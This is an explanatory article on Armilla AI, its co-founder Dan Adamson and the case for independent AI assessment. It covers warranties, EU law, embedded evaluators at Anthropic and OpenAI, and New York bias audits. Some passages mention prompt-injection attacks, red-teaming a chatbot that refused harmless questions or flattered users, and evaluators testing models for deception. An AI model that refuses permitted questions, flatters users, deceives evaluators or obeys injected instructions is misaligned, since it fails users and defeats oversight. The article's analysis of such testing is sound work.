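# Dan Adamson's case for independent third-party assessment of AI models

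## Dan Adamson, Armilla and the argument for an outside check

An independent assessment of an AI system is testing and review by a body that neither built the system nor is buying it. It is part of AI assurance, which means producing evidence (tests, audits, certificates) that a system does what its maker claims. The usual alternative is self-attestation, in which a developer states that its system meets a requirement, based only on its own testing. Dan Adamson, a software entrepreneur, co-founded the Toronto company Armilla AI and was its first chief executive. Armilla came to argue that organisations buying AI cannot rely on what developers say about their own systems, so someone independent should test those systems. Adamson made only part of that case himself, and the rest came from his colleagues and some unsigned company texts.

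Before Armilla, Adamson's companies built search tools for fields where missing a fact can have serious consequences. He was chief architect of Medstory, a search engine for health information, according to his speaker biography in TIFA's *Critical Conversations* (2023), the programme of a panel at Toronto's festival of authors. Microsoft (2007) announced a deal to buy Medstory. In 2010 Adamson founded OutsideIQ in Toronto. Its product, DDIQ, let banks and other large firms check on a customer or business partner without taking that party's word. It scanned public sources and turned the findings into a report that an auditor could follow. Exiger (2017), a compliance company, announced in April 2017 that it had bought OutsideIQ, and Finovate's *OutsideIQ Acquired by Global Compliance Specialist, Exiger* gives a reported price of US$22 million. Exiger itself was founded in 2013 to carry out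 court-mandated oversight of the bank HSBC.

Adamson started Armilla in 2020 with Karthik Ramakrishnan, who came from the Canadian company Element AI, and Rahm Hafiz, who had worked with Adamson at OutsideIQ and Exiger. Some later accounts leave Adamson out. For example, Ivey's business-school case study *Virtually Guaranteed by Armilla AI* (2025) names only Ramakrishnan as founder.

### Who can do the checking

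A developer can test its own system, a buyer can test a system before buying it, or an independent body can test it for either or both. Quality managers call these first-party, second-party and third-party checks. The developer has the best access, since it holds the training data and can look inside the model, but it also has the most to gain from a good result. The buyer wants the truth and knows how it will use the product, but it typically sees the system only from outside and may have no staff who know how to test it. An independent body has no stake in the sale, although somebody has to pay for its work.

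Most accounts treat in-house and outside testing as complementary. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, takes this view of in-house, second-party and third-party evaluation, and credits third-party evaluation with the greatest independence. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* adds that outsiders have a wider range of expertise and so cover more of the ways people really use a system. Both works are mainly about general-purpose AI and outside researchers who look for flaws. A commercial assessor hired by a vendor is in a different position, and some AI researchers would call it "second-party" for that reason.

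The phrase "third party" is also confusing. It can mean an independent assessor, but in the "third-party risk management" programmes that large companies run, it means the supplier, which the buyer vets. Armilla has sold both independent assessments and help with those programmes, and its texts use the phrase in both senses. "Vendor risk management" is a clearer name for the buyer's process.

### The argument from what buyers cannot see

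Armilla AI (2023) gave the fullest statement of its argument in an unsigned text of 8 August 2023 that announced new services for buyers and sellers of AI. The company begins by saying that generative AI had brought a wave of applications that were "harder to scrutinize", and that many organisations buying them were only beginning to work out their own policies and controls.

When Armilla launched in 2021, Ramakrishnan said the company had found hidden biases in data that counted against new immigrants in credit decisions, and models that charged single women more for home insurance. Either fault shows up only when someone deliberately compares groups. A buyer would have trouble noticing it from a demonstration, or even from months of ordinary use, because each decision looks reasonable and the average accuracy can be fine.

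An adviser to private-equity investors describes the same problem from the buying side. In the forum post *How can we effectively validate AI claims in software*, the adviser reports that vendors advertise precise accuracy percentages and that investors and procurement teams have "no real means to reliably verify these claims". The adviser is trying to build an evaluation product, so they have a commercial interest too.

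Sellers can exaggerate when buyers cannot check their claims. The August 2023 text cites the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, which had recently warned about AI companies making false or unsubstantiated claims about quality. In Armilla AI's *Armilla Assurance Launches Armilla Guaranteed* (2023), a press release from that September, Ramakrishnan added that companies were deploying vendors' products "while absorbing the risk of these models". A vendor that has already collected its licence fee loses less from a failure than the customer does.

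Adamson's closest remark is about haste rather than exaggeration. In June 2023 he told the business news site The Logic that companies were stuck in an "arms race" and could either release something "half-baked" or fall behind their competitors (Got, 2023, *Armilla AI launches AutoAlign product to help enterprises test generative AI*).

The August text then claims that the damage spreads to honest sellers. A "trust deficit" was making it harder for "even the most responsible companies" to sell good products. The text doesn't mention economics, but the economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the example of used cars. Suppose half of the document-reading tools on the market are worth $100,000 a year to a buyer and half are worth $20,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer no more than the average, $60,000. If a good tool costs $70,000 a year to build and support,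 its maker drops out, and buyers who realise this cut their offers to $20,000. If there were a $10,000 test that only good tools passed, the maker of a good tool could take it and charge, say, $90,000, and both the maker and the buyer would gain.

Independent evidence is supposed to do that, and the August text concludes that "some form of independent verification is now critical". In a joint release in December 2023, Armilla and the RAI Institute (2023), a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, said that enterprises were looking for ways to verify AI vendors and that vendors were looking for ways to build "evidence-based trust".

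The logic seems sound as far as it goes, but it depends largely on two conditions. Bad products have to fail the test, or their vendors have to find passing it too expensive, and buyers have to believe the result. If a poor tool can get the same certificate for the same $10,000, buyers still can't tell it from a good one, and everyone is paying for certificates. Independent assessment is also only one way to supply credible evidence. A buyer can run a trial on its own data, or a vendor can promise a refund if the product underperforms. Armilla itself soon added a promise of that kind to its assessments.

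The evidence for the trust deficit is weaker than the reasoning. Armilla cited its conversations with vendors over the previous year and a figure from Stanford's 2023 AI Index, which found that recorded AI incidents and controversies had risen 26-fold since 2012. Worse AI products would raise that count, but so would the large increases in AI use and in the number of people recording failures. The count also doesn't measure whether buyers were turning down good products. The only evidence for that is Armilla's own account, and the company was launching a remedy in the same text.

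### What Adamson himself argued

Adamson's public remarks are narrower. In Armilla's launch release he said that AI governance "doesn't even exist". He gave his fullest interview a month later, to Borthwick (2021) for *Startup aims to make it easier to deploy trustworthy and responsible AI*. He said that the industry had to get better, with "a lot more disclosure" and more robust models "so all of society benefits". Governments were still working out how to regulate AI, and he wanted private companies to act now. He said that he and his colleagues had seen some good practices, some things done very badly, and "nothing done great".

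He conceded in the same interview that technology was only part of the answer, but thought it could help companies honour a "right to explainability", the idea that people subject to an automated decision should be able to learn how the system reached it. He wanted policymakers to know that the tools for this already existed.

None of this strictly requires an outsider. Making a model more robust is mostly the developer's job. Disclosure addresses the same gap in buyers' knowledge, but it is still self-attestation if the developer writes it based on its own tests.

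Adamson has no known published remarks on self-attestation itself. The description of his 13-minute interview on AI Partnerships Corp.'s *AIP Podcast Episode 53* covers only the security product he was then selling. His closest statement is in a June 2024 press release from AutoAlign, the company he ran after Armilla: "AI hazard mitigation should not be left to model providers". He was talking about who should install protections, and the release was promoting ones that AutoAlign sold.

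That release also fits awkwardly with the general case for outside assessment. It reports that AutoAlign's software raised the share of prompt-injection attacks (hidden instructions that hijack a model) that GPT-4 resisted from 14.3% to 100%, and the share that Claude 3 Haiku resisted from 38.4% to 100%. The figures may well be right, but they come from AutoAlign's own white paper, and Armilla had told buyers not to settle for a vendor's claims about itself.

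### From testing software to outside assessor

When Armilla AI launched on 21 October 2021, with $1.5 million in funding, it sold a platform that companies used to test their own machine-learning models, rather than independent assessments. The software ran more than 50 automated tests for accuracy, robustness, bias and data drift (the gradual departure of live data from the data a model was trained on). A component called FingerPrint identified the most sensitive and risky parts of a model so that the customer could monitor them once the model was in use. The platform logged every test, problem and fix, and managers and compliance staff could see the results alongside the data scientists. Adamson told Borthwick that competitors sold separate tools for bias, explainability or governance, and that Armilla's strength was combining them.

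This was a better set of tools for first-party checking. A careful log helps an outsider who reviews the model later, but the company that built the model still chose what to test and what to do about the results.

In the launch release, Yoshua Bengio, not Adamson, spoke of a "growing need for independent validation" and said it deserved as much attention and money as building the models. Bengio is a Turing Award-winning AI researcher and an investor in Armilla. It is unclear what the validation would be independent of, since the customer ran the software. In banking, the phrase often means review by a separate team inside the same bank. Bengio may have meant something similar, since Armilla first targeted regulated sectors such as finance.

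An undated partnership notice, probably from 2022, from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, shows the company partway through the change. Clients still ran the platform themselves, but one of its stated purposes was now to "support independent assessment and audit" under emerging rules and standards. By August 2023 Armilla was providing assessments to AI vendors and helping enterprise buyers vet their suppliers. The tests had much in common with those of 2021, but Armilla was now vouching for the products it tested.

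On 28 September 2023 Armilla Assurance, a sister company that Adamson had also co-founded, announced independent assessments with an insurer-backed warranty. On the same day Armilla AI (2023) launched AutoGuard, a "firewall" meant to stop generative models from producing harmful or invented output, so the two companies between them assessed AI products and sold a tool to improve them.

Ramakrishnan, as chief executive of Armilla Assurance, presented the assessments to the press, for instance in VentureBeat's *Armilla offers verification and warranties for enterprises using AI models*. Two days after the double launch, the Toronto festival still listed Adamson as chief executive of Armilla AI. By mid-December, Ramakrishnan had that title in the RAI Institute's release.

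### The AutoAlign spin-off

AutoAlign announced on 23 April 2024 that it had spun off from Armilla, with Adamson as interim chief executive and Hafiz as chief technology officer. AutoAlign, which had begun as an Armilla product in June 2023, took the protective software, and Armilla kept the insurance side. Adamson said in the press release that model security and AI insurance each needed its own company to serve customers properly. He told VentureBeat more bluntly that there was "an inherent conflict" in protecting AI systems, making them more robust, "and then going and insuring them".

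A company that has sold a customer a fix has a reason to believe that the fix works. If it then decides whether the customer's system is a good risk, it is judging its own work, and whoever bears the losses needs an honest answer. This is the closest Adamson comes to a principle of independence. It is a good principle, but narrower than the general case for outside assessment. He was separating repair from insurance, and he did not discuss whether an assessor can be neutral about a vendor that pays its fee.

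AutoAlign said in 2024 that Adamson would stay involved with Armilla, but his public statements since then have been about other things. In March 2025 he was promoting a browser extension that fact-checks AI-generated text. A month later his profile at the Global Innovation Summit (2025) described AutoAlign as a maker of AI for industrial and technical work.

Armilla's sharper statements on outside testing therefore come from other people. Philip Dawson, a senior colleague of Ramakrishnan's, described both Armilla and the auditing firm Eticas as "surfacing the risks that internal teams miss" (*From Audit to Insurance*, 2026). Armilla AI's unsigned *Building the Infrastructure for Insurable AI* (2025) says that trust in AI "can't be declared". The company's current sales page, *Assess Risk*, also unsigned, makes the most direct comparison with a developer's own testing. It says that when a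 regulator, investor or buyer asks for proof that an AI system is trustworthy, "an internal test report rarely settles it".

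## How Armilla assessed AI products for vendors and buyers

Armilla and its client began an assessment by settling what the product would be used for and a few measures of success, called key performance indicators (KPIs). A model that is good enough for one job may fail at another. One of Armilla's first clients, BUDDI AI, sells software that turns patients' charts into billing codes. According to Armilla AI's *Armilla Launches Armilla Guaranteed™* (2023), BUDDI AI guaranteed hospitals that the software would code over 70% of charts a month automatically, at 95% accuracy. Both numbers are needed, since a tool can look very accurate if it passes every hard chart to a person.

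Armilla next reviewed documents and controls. Armilla AI's *Guarantee performance, accelerate sales*, a sales page for vendors, describes this step as technical questions about the data, the model, and how the vendor developed and checked it. Armilla then wrote a testing plan that non-technical staff could also follow, and ran the tests. The company counts "100+" risk factors per assessment, under headings such as accuracy, bias, explainability, security and oversight. Armilla AI's *About Armilla* reports more than 500 completed evaluations. Both figures come from the company, and it is unclear what counts as one evaluation. The risk factors may not each have a test, because some concern the vendor's procedures.

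### From tests to a seal

For example, Armilla assessed Private AI's software, which finds and removes personal details from documents, mainly by measuring the percentage of those details that the model missed. That seems like the right choice, since one missed social security number usually does more harm than a few words blacked out needlessly. According to Armilla AI's *Private AI's PII Redaction Model* (2024), the assessors used documents from Private AI and added outside data and their own, which makes it harder for a vendor to pass by supplying easy examples. To test fairness, they checked whether the model recognised names from different demographic groups equally well. To test robustness, they changed the capitalisation and added errors like those that scanning produces.

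The model passed in every area and beat its targets, but the published summary gives neither the targets nor the scores. A buyer needs both because Armilla tailored its tests to the client's own KPIs, so the standard for passing could have been demanding or fairly easy.

Chatbots need a different set of tests. In Armilla AI's *Large Telco* (2024), the assessors put 15,000 prompts to a telecoms company's customer-service chatbot. They measured how often it gave wrong answers, refused harmless questions or told users what they wanted to hear. They also red-teamed it, which means they deliberately tried to make it misbehave. Armilla reports that it found 30% more issues than the company's internal team, and that the results led to new guardrails. This is Armilla's most direct evidence that outside assessors find problems internal teams miss. It would be stronger if Armilla gave the number and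 severity of the issues, because 30% more could mean 13 instead of 10, and they could be serious or trivial.

At the September 2023 launch, Armilla said an assessment took "just a few hours", but on its vendor page it promises completion in as little as one week. A few hours is plausible for automated tests, but not for a serious review of how a vendor manages its data.

At the end of an assessment, the client received a full internal report with suggested fixes and a public report for the vendor's clients and partners, according to Armilla AI's *Solutions for AI assessment & risk transfer*. A product that passed could also carry the "Armilla Verified" seal.

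The seal can leave out much of what an assessment found. SkyHive, whose software extracts skills from CVs, earned the seal, and Armilla AI published the results in unusual detail. When the assessors removed demographic details from CVs, 97.5% of the extracted skills stayed the same. When they inserted irrelevant text, including passages from novels, the software still identified skills with 95% accuracy. However, replacing words with synonyms reduced the overlap in extracted skills by 19%. That is a real weakness in a hiring tool, since two people can describe the same experience differently.

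The bias check covered only the 30 most frequently extracted skills. It also left out intersectional groups, such as women of a particular ethnicity, for lack of data. Armilla concluded that it had found "no evidence of bias", but SkyHive (2024) advertised the models as certified "Free of AI Bias", a much stronger claim.

### Two kinds of customer

Vendors paid Armilla for evidence they could show buyers. Armilla also offered to design and run vendor risk management programmes for enterprise buyers, with automated risk scores and continuing monitoring. The tests may be much the same for both, but a vendor wants to know whether its product meets a target worth advertising, while a buyer wants to know whether the product will work on the buyer's own data and whether a competing product would work better.

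Assessment costs less overall when the vendor pays for it. One80 Intermediaries, an insurance intermediary that offered Armilla's warranty, listed an assessment fee of $10,000 to $20,000 in its *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024). One fee covered a model regardless of how many clients bought it. If 20 hospitals each commissioned their own $15,000 assessment of the same product, they would spend $300,000 in total for roughly the same information. However, an assessor paid by the vendor has a conflict of interest.

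Buyers can still require vendors to get an independent assessment. Accend, which automates the checks that banks and fintech companies run on business customers, hired Armilla AI because a large fintech required an independent audit as part of Accend's bid for a contract. Armilla AI's *KYC Automation Vendor* (2024) describes the case without naming the vendor, and Armilla AI's *Accend's Business Risk Evaluation System* (2024) gives the findings. The system passed in all areas, although its classifications varied slightly from one run to the next.

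Armilla AI (2025) announced that TELUS, the Canadian telecoms company, had commissioned an assessment, in English and French, of a support chatbot it runs for its own customers. TELUS is therefore not clearly a vendor or a buyer.

Philip Dawson had urged buyers to ask for this kind of evidence in March 2023, five months before Armilla announced the new services. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto research centre where Dawson was also policy lead, republished his Armilla article as *Buyer beware of the generative AI bandwagon*. He told companies to set up their own AI policies first. Then, before buying a product, they should commission an independent audit or risk assessment, or ask the vendor for the results of one. He thought large companies would find this familiar because they already vet technology suppliers for information security. He said buyers should also ask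 for documents on the data the vendor used to train and test the model.

Dawson wanted auditors to examine both the underlying language model and whatever the vendor had built on top of it. A vendor selling a contract-review tool, for example, often rents the language model from another company. If that model tends to invent facts, the tool may too, and a short trial might not reveal the problem. So Dawson recommended testing the model for performance, fairness and robustness. The application needs its own tests, such as for accuracy, tone and offensive language in the setting where people will use it, because even a strong model can give bad answers if the application supplies the wrong documents.

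This is good advice, but it is hard to follow in full because an assessor hired by the application's vendor can usually only query the rented model from outside. Dawson himself noted that language-model developers were reluctant to disclose what was in their training data.

### The HR tool that summarised employee comments

Armilla AI's *Assessment of LLM-Powered Employee Feedback Solution for an HRTech Vendor* (2024) shows why the application layer matters. The vendor runs staff surveys for organisations with hundreds or thousands of employees. It was probably WorkTango, whose product chief gives a testimonial nearly identical to the vendor's in Armilla AI's *Assess Risk With the AI Experts*. The vendor was about to launch a feature that used a commercial language model to summarise employees' written comments by theme and sentiment. It had no AI team and couldn't evaluate the feature properly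 itself. It wanted to know whether the summaries reflected what employees had written, and whether the tool was biased against any demographic group.

To test a summariser, an assessor would ideally have many comments with agreed right answers, such as "negative and about pay". To test it for bias, the assessor also needs to know which demographic group each writer belongs to. The vendor could give Armilla only a small, unlabelled sample, so Armilla generated proxy labels to stand in for the right answers, created additional data, and estimated each writer's demographic group.

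It then checked the summaries for errors and invented content, and compared groups using the "impact ratio" from New York City's bias audit law. In hiring, this is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, so a ratio of 1 means the tool selects both groups at the same rate.

Armilla found that the tool produced summaries inconsistently. It traced this to how the application fed data to the language model and recommended a fix before launch. The differences between demographic groups were small enough to be acceptable under the New York law.

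The first finding is more trustworthy because an assessor can detect inconsistency without labels, by running the same comments through a tool several times and comparing the summaries.

The fairness finding depends on the imputed group labels, and errors in them tend to hide bias. Suppose a tool gives favourable results to 60% of one group and 40% of another, for an impact ratio of 0.67. If the groups are the same size and the assessor assigns a random fifth of each to the wrong group, the measured rates become 56% and 44%, and the ratio rises to 0.79 even though the tool's results haven't changed.

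The city's official guidance, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), doesn't allow this method in audits under New York's law because it rules out imputed or inferred demographic data. Armilla acknowledged that the law did not strictly cover the comment summariser, so it broke no rule there. But it had also inferred gender and ethnicity from people's names in Armilla AI's *Applicant Scoring Vendor* (2024), which reports that the result satisfied regulators. Armilla AI's *Tier 1 Management Consultancy* (2024) describes a test with 42 jobs and 438 employees that used the same method, and claims that the assessment allowed the client to comply with the New York law. That claim appears to conflict with the city's guidance, which had been issued more than a year earlier.

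A small sample also limits what anyone can say about accuracy. If an assessor checks 100 comments and finds that the tool misrepresented none of them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (at the 95% confidence level), or about 150 errors in a survey with 5,000 comments. Synthetic comments can help to stress the tool, but they reflect what their maker expects employees to write, so they are a poor test of how it handles sarcasm, local slang or a complaint that comes up at only one site. If another language model supplied the proxy labels, that model could make the same mistakes as the tool and mark them as correct.

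### The performance warranty

From September 2023, a performance warranty backed Armilla's assessments, mostly with other companies' money. Armilla tested the product and awarded the seal. If the product later missed its agreed KPIs, the buyer got the licence fee back. The insurers Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer were responsible for honouring the warranty, according to Armilla AI (2024). The promised result could be technical or commercial. Armilla AI's *AI Warranties Gain Ground* (2025) gives the examples of an underwriting model that is 92% accurate on a defined dataset and a customer-service chatbot that cuts escalations by 20%.

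Under sample terms from One80 Intermediaries, the policy lasted a year and insured the buyer for up to the annual cost of the model. Before claiming, the buyer had to notify the vendor and give it time to fix the problem. The warranty did not cover failures caused by an attack or by changes the vendor made to the model after the assessment. It also did not apply if the buyer's data was incomplete or misleading compared with the data that Armilla had tested.

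Insurers have good reasons for such exclusions, but these cover some very common ways AI products fail. Vendors update their products often, and a buyer's data may increasingly differ from the test data. A buyer could easily end up arguing about whether the model caused a failure.

The payment was also limited to what the buyer had paid for the product, even if the failure cost the buyer more. VentureBeat pointed out at the launch that this was a warranty, not liability insurance. If a hospital paid $100,000 for coding software and lost $1 million in rejected insurance claims because the software missed its target, it could recover at most $100,000. Liability cover came later, as a separate product.

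In principle, a buyer can learn something about a product from the price of its warranty. Lin (2023) reported in *Is Your AI Model Going Off the Rails?* that the premium was a percentage of the licence fee and rose with the risk and complexity of the model. Armilla judged that risk on eight factors, including who built the model, its training data, its test results and how the customer used it.

In a hypothetical example, two products each cost $100,000 a year. One has a 2% chance of failing in a way that triggers full repayment, and the other has a 20% chance, so the expected repayments are $2,000 and $20,000. If the assessor could tell the products apart, the insurer would have to charge about ten times as much for the second warranty, before adding its own costs and profit, and a buyer who saw both prices would know which product was riskier. If the assessor couldn't, the insurer would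 expect to pay out $11,000 on average and would charge the same for both, so the buyer couldn't use the price to judge which product was better.

One80's sample premium was 3% to 5% of the subscription, or $3,000 to $5,000 in this example. That would cover the safer product, but the insurers would lose an average of at least $15,000 a year on the riskier one. Those premiums make sense if Armilla turned away products like the riskier one. They also make sense if the exclusions and the repair period kept most failures from becoming claims, which would be much less reassuring to a buyer.

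In 2023 nobody had much data to settle this. Lin noted that insurers lacked a history of how AI models performed in business, so Armilla and its backers relied on their own expertise to set prices. They could learn fairly quickly if they sold enough warranties. With 20 products of each kind, they could expect about four of the risky ones to fail and probably none of the safe ones.

### Faster sales

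Armilla's customers mostly praise what the assessments and warranties did for their sales. Private AI's chief executive, Patricia Thaine, called the verification and warranty "a powerful asset in sales cycles". BUDDI AI's chief executive said at the launch that the warranty had greatly helped to shorten sales to hospitals. SkyHive's technology chief credited Armilla with making the business more attractive to customers, and Armilla AI's *SkyHive's Applicant Screening Skills Models Now Verified* (2024) partly credits the assessment for the company's acquisition that year.

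The testimonials may well be sincere, though Armilla chose which ones to publish. Sales would speed up if buyers had been holding back for lack of evidence, but they would also speed up if buyers trusted a seal that meant very little. The fault that Armilla found in the HR tool before launch is better evidence that assessments improve products. Showing that assessed products are safer in general would require comparing their failure rates with those of similar unassessed products. Even that comparison could mislead, because vendors who volunteer for testing probably have better products to begin with.

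## Self-assessment by developers and the doubts about hired auditors

Armilla's argument depends on outside assessors finding problems that developers can't or won't find alone. Developers have some good replies, and the first is that they know their systems best. They know what went into a model's training data, which faults they have already fixed and where the model tends to break. An outsider has to rediscover much of this. When Armilla assessed the HR tool that summarised employee comments, it had so little labelled data that it had to generate stand-ins for the right answers. A developer with the full survey records and staff to label them could have run a better accuracy test.

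Developers can also test continuously. An outside assessment describes the version the assessor saw, and a software vendor may release a new version every two weeks. Assessing 26 versions a year would cost $390,000 at $15,000 each, the middle of One80's range for Armilla's fee. Once a developer has built automated tests, it can run them on every version for little more than the cost of computing.

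Finally, self-assessment keeps confidential information within the company. A thorough outside assessor may need to see a model's internals, how the developer trained it, or customers' records. Any of that could leak to a competitor, and details of a model's safeguards could help criminals get around them.

Large AI developers make a version of this case through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In a 2025 report, the Forum says that third-party assessments can complement internal safety work but don't replace it. Outsiders can repeat or review a developer's tests, try their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks, for example on biological weapons. The Forum adds that few organisations can do this work well, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. In its account, developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deep the assessments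 go.

The same report gives a good reason not to rely on in-house tests alone. The Forum says outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find subtle problems, such as coding errors, biased scoring or results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. Even a knowledgeable and honest team can miss these problems.

The case for self-assessment is also much weaker for small vendors than for the Forum's members. The HR vendor had no AI team, so without an outside assessment it could realistically have done very little assessment of its own.

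### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act mostly lets developers assess themselves. Article 43 covers conformity assessment, the formal check a provider must complete before selling a high-risk AI system. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and education, the provider follows a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the system complies.

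Biometric systems are the main exception on that list. Their providers need an outside body to assess them unless they have fully applied recognised European standards, in which case they can choose to do the assessment themselves. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the check that existing product law requires, which often involves an outside body.

The Act's preamble gives certifiers' limited experience with AI as one reason for this choice, which it presents as suitable for an initial phase. Internal control is stricter than ordinary self-attestation because authorities can demand the documents later and fine a large provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But it means the law doesn't require outside assessment of hiring and credit tools, which Armilla was keen to test.

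It will take some time to learn how well internal control works. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reply to most of the developers' points. They say that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They see secrecy as a reason to have auditors, since the public can't see the evidence and someone has to examine it on the public's behalf. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and security testers under strict terms. To deal with constant updates,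 Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the system changes significantly, with automated monitoring between deeper reviews.

They also propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception. The authors put the best current practice at level 1 and say that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. So even supporters of outside audits don't think audits can currently rule out a determined lie. Many of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, and Yoshua Bengio, the Armilla investor, is a co-author.

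Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, concedes part of the developers' point about access. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late to catch some of the worst failures, which can arise during development or while the company is using the model internally. It proposes putting outside evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

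Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in October 2026 that it had begun to do this with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

Three weeks later, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for over eleven weeks, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had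 found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

The assessment also shows what access can add. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may have been accurate, but only someone who read the private report could have noticed the difference.

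OpenAI has moved in the same direction. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and the company's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

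The access is limited in scope and time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo is allowed to explain the limits of its work publicly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the assessors but agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

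### Who chooses and pays

Good access doesn't help much if the assessor has a reason to be lenient. A vendor that chooses and pays its assessor can hire a different one next year if it dislikes the result. The assessor can keep the client happy without lying, because an assessment involves many judgement calls, such as which measures to use, how hard to make the tests and whether to include a weakness in the public summary.

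This objection applies to much of Armilla's business. Private AI, SkyHive and BUDDI AI were vendors that wanted evidence to show buyers, and Armilla agreed with its clients on how to measure success. It still reported some faults, including SkyHive's weakness with synonyms. Its published assessments are mostly favourable, but this is weak evidence of leniency, since a vendor whose product failed would be unlikely to want the results published.

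The conflict of interest that Adamson named when AutoAlign left Armilla was a different one, between protecting AI systems and insuring them.

The performance warranty might correct the incentive, because a lenient assessment could lead to claims, but how well this works depends on who pays them. Suppose that an assessor can keep a client who will pay another $15,000 next year by passing a weak product, and that the product has a 20% chance of triggering repayment of a $100,000 licence fee. The expected cost is $20,000, so an assessor that bore all of it would lose money by being lenient. If insurers bore 90% of it, the assessor's expected cost would be only $2,000, and it would make money by being lenient.

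Insurers had to honour Armilla's warranties, so Armilla itself was probably under little direct pressure. The indirect pressure may have been stronger, because insurers that kept losing money on products Armilla had passed would presumably stop backing it, which would end the warranty business.

Even a well-designed warranty protects only the buyer, and only on the agreed measures. If a hiring tool meets its accuracy target but unfairly rejects older applicants, the employer has no claim, so an assessor worried about claims would have no extra reason to look for that fault.

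### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of compulsory outside testing in which the employer picks and pays the auditor. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and post a summary online. Armilla AI sold these audits, and its undated sales page, *NYC's Mandatory Bias Audits*, promises one that is "fully independent and impartial" and lists HR software vendors among the businesses likely to be affected.

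The audits report impact ratios by sex and ethnic group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.6. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. However, the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors, in the law's first months. The interviewees disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. The law forbids auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but many were working for companies they already knew. Some also sold advice on fixing problems, and two said this consulting paid better than the audits. Two interviewees worried that the audit fee itself could compromise independence.

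The auditors also had a lot of freedom in how they handled data. One said it would be easy to pick rows from a client's records that "would give stellar results", although that auditor and others said they would never do so. Some inferred ethnicity and sex from names, although the city prohibits this. Armilla made the same inferences when it assessed an applicant-scoring tool. One client that had no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women.

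Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding every audit that employers and vendors had posted by November 2024. Their 2025 paper, *Auditing the Audits*, analyzes 116 audits from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the payment objection, because hired auditors reported unflattering numbers when the law prescribed the formula. It doesn't show that half the tools were biased, since each audit can contain many ratios and those for small groups can be low by chance.

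The data behind the ratios was often poor, with some applicants' sex or ethnicity missing in 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 40 of 100 women, giving women a ratio of 0.8, but the audit leaves out another 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Using this kind of worst case, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed, more realistically, that the missing applicants resembled the others.

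Some audits used test data that had little to do with the tool. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Another auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool.

Published audits may also overrepresent good results. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports. The researchers suspected that companies were withholding bad results, since lawyers might consider breaking the law less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. Many employers may also have decided that the law didn't cover their tools, a decision it largely left to them.

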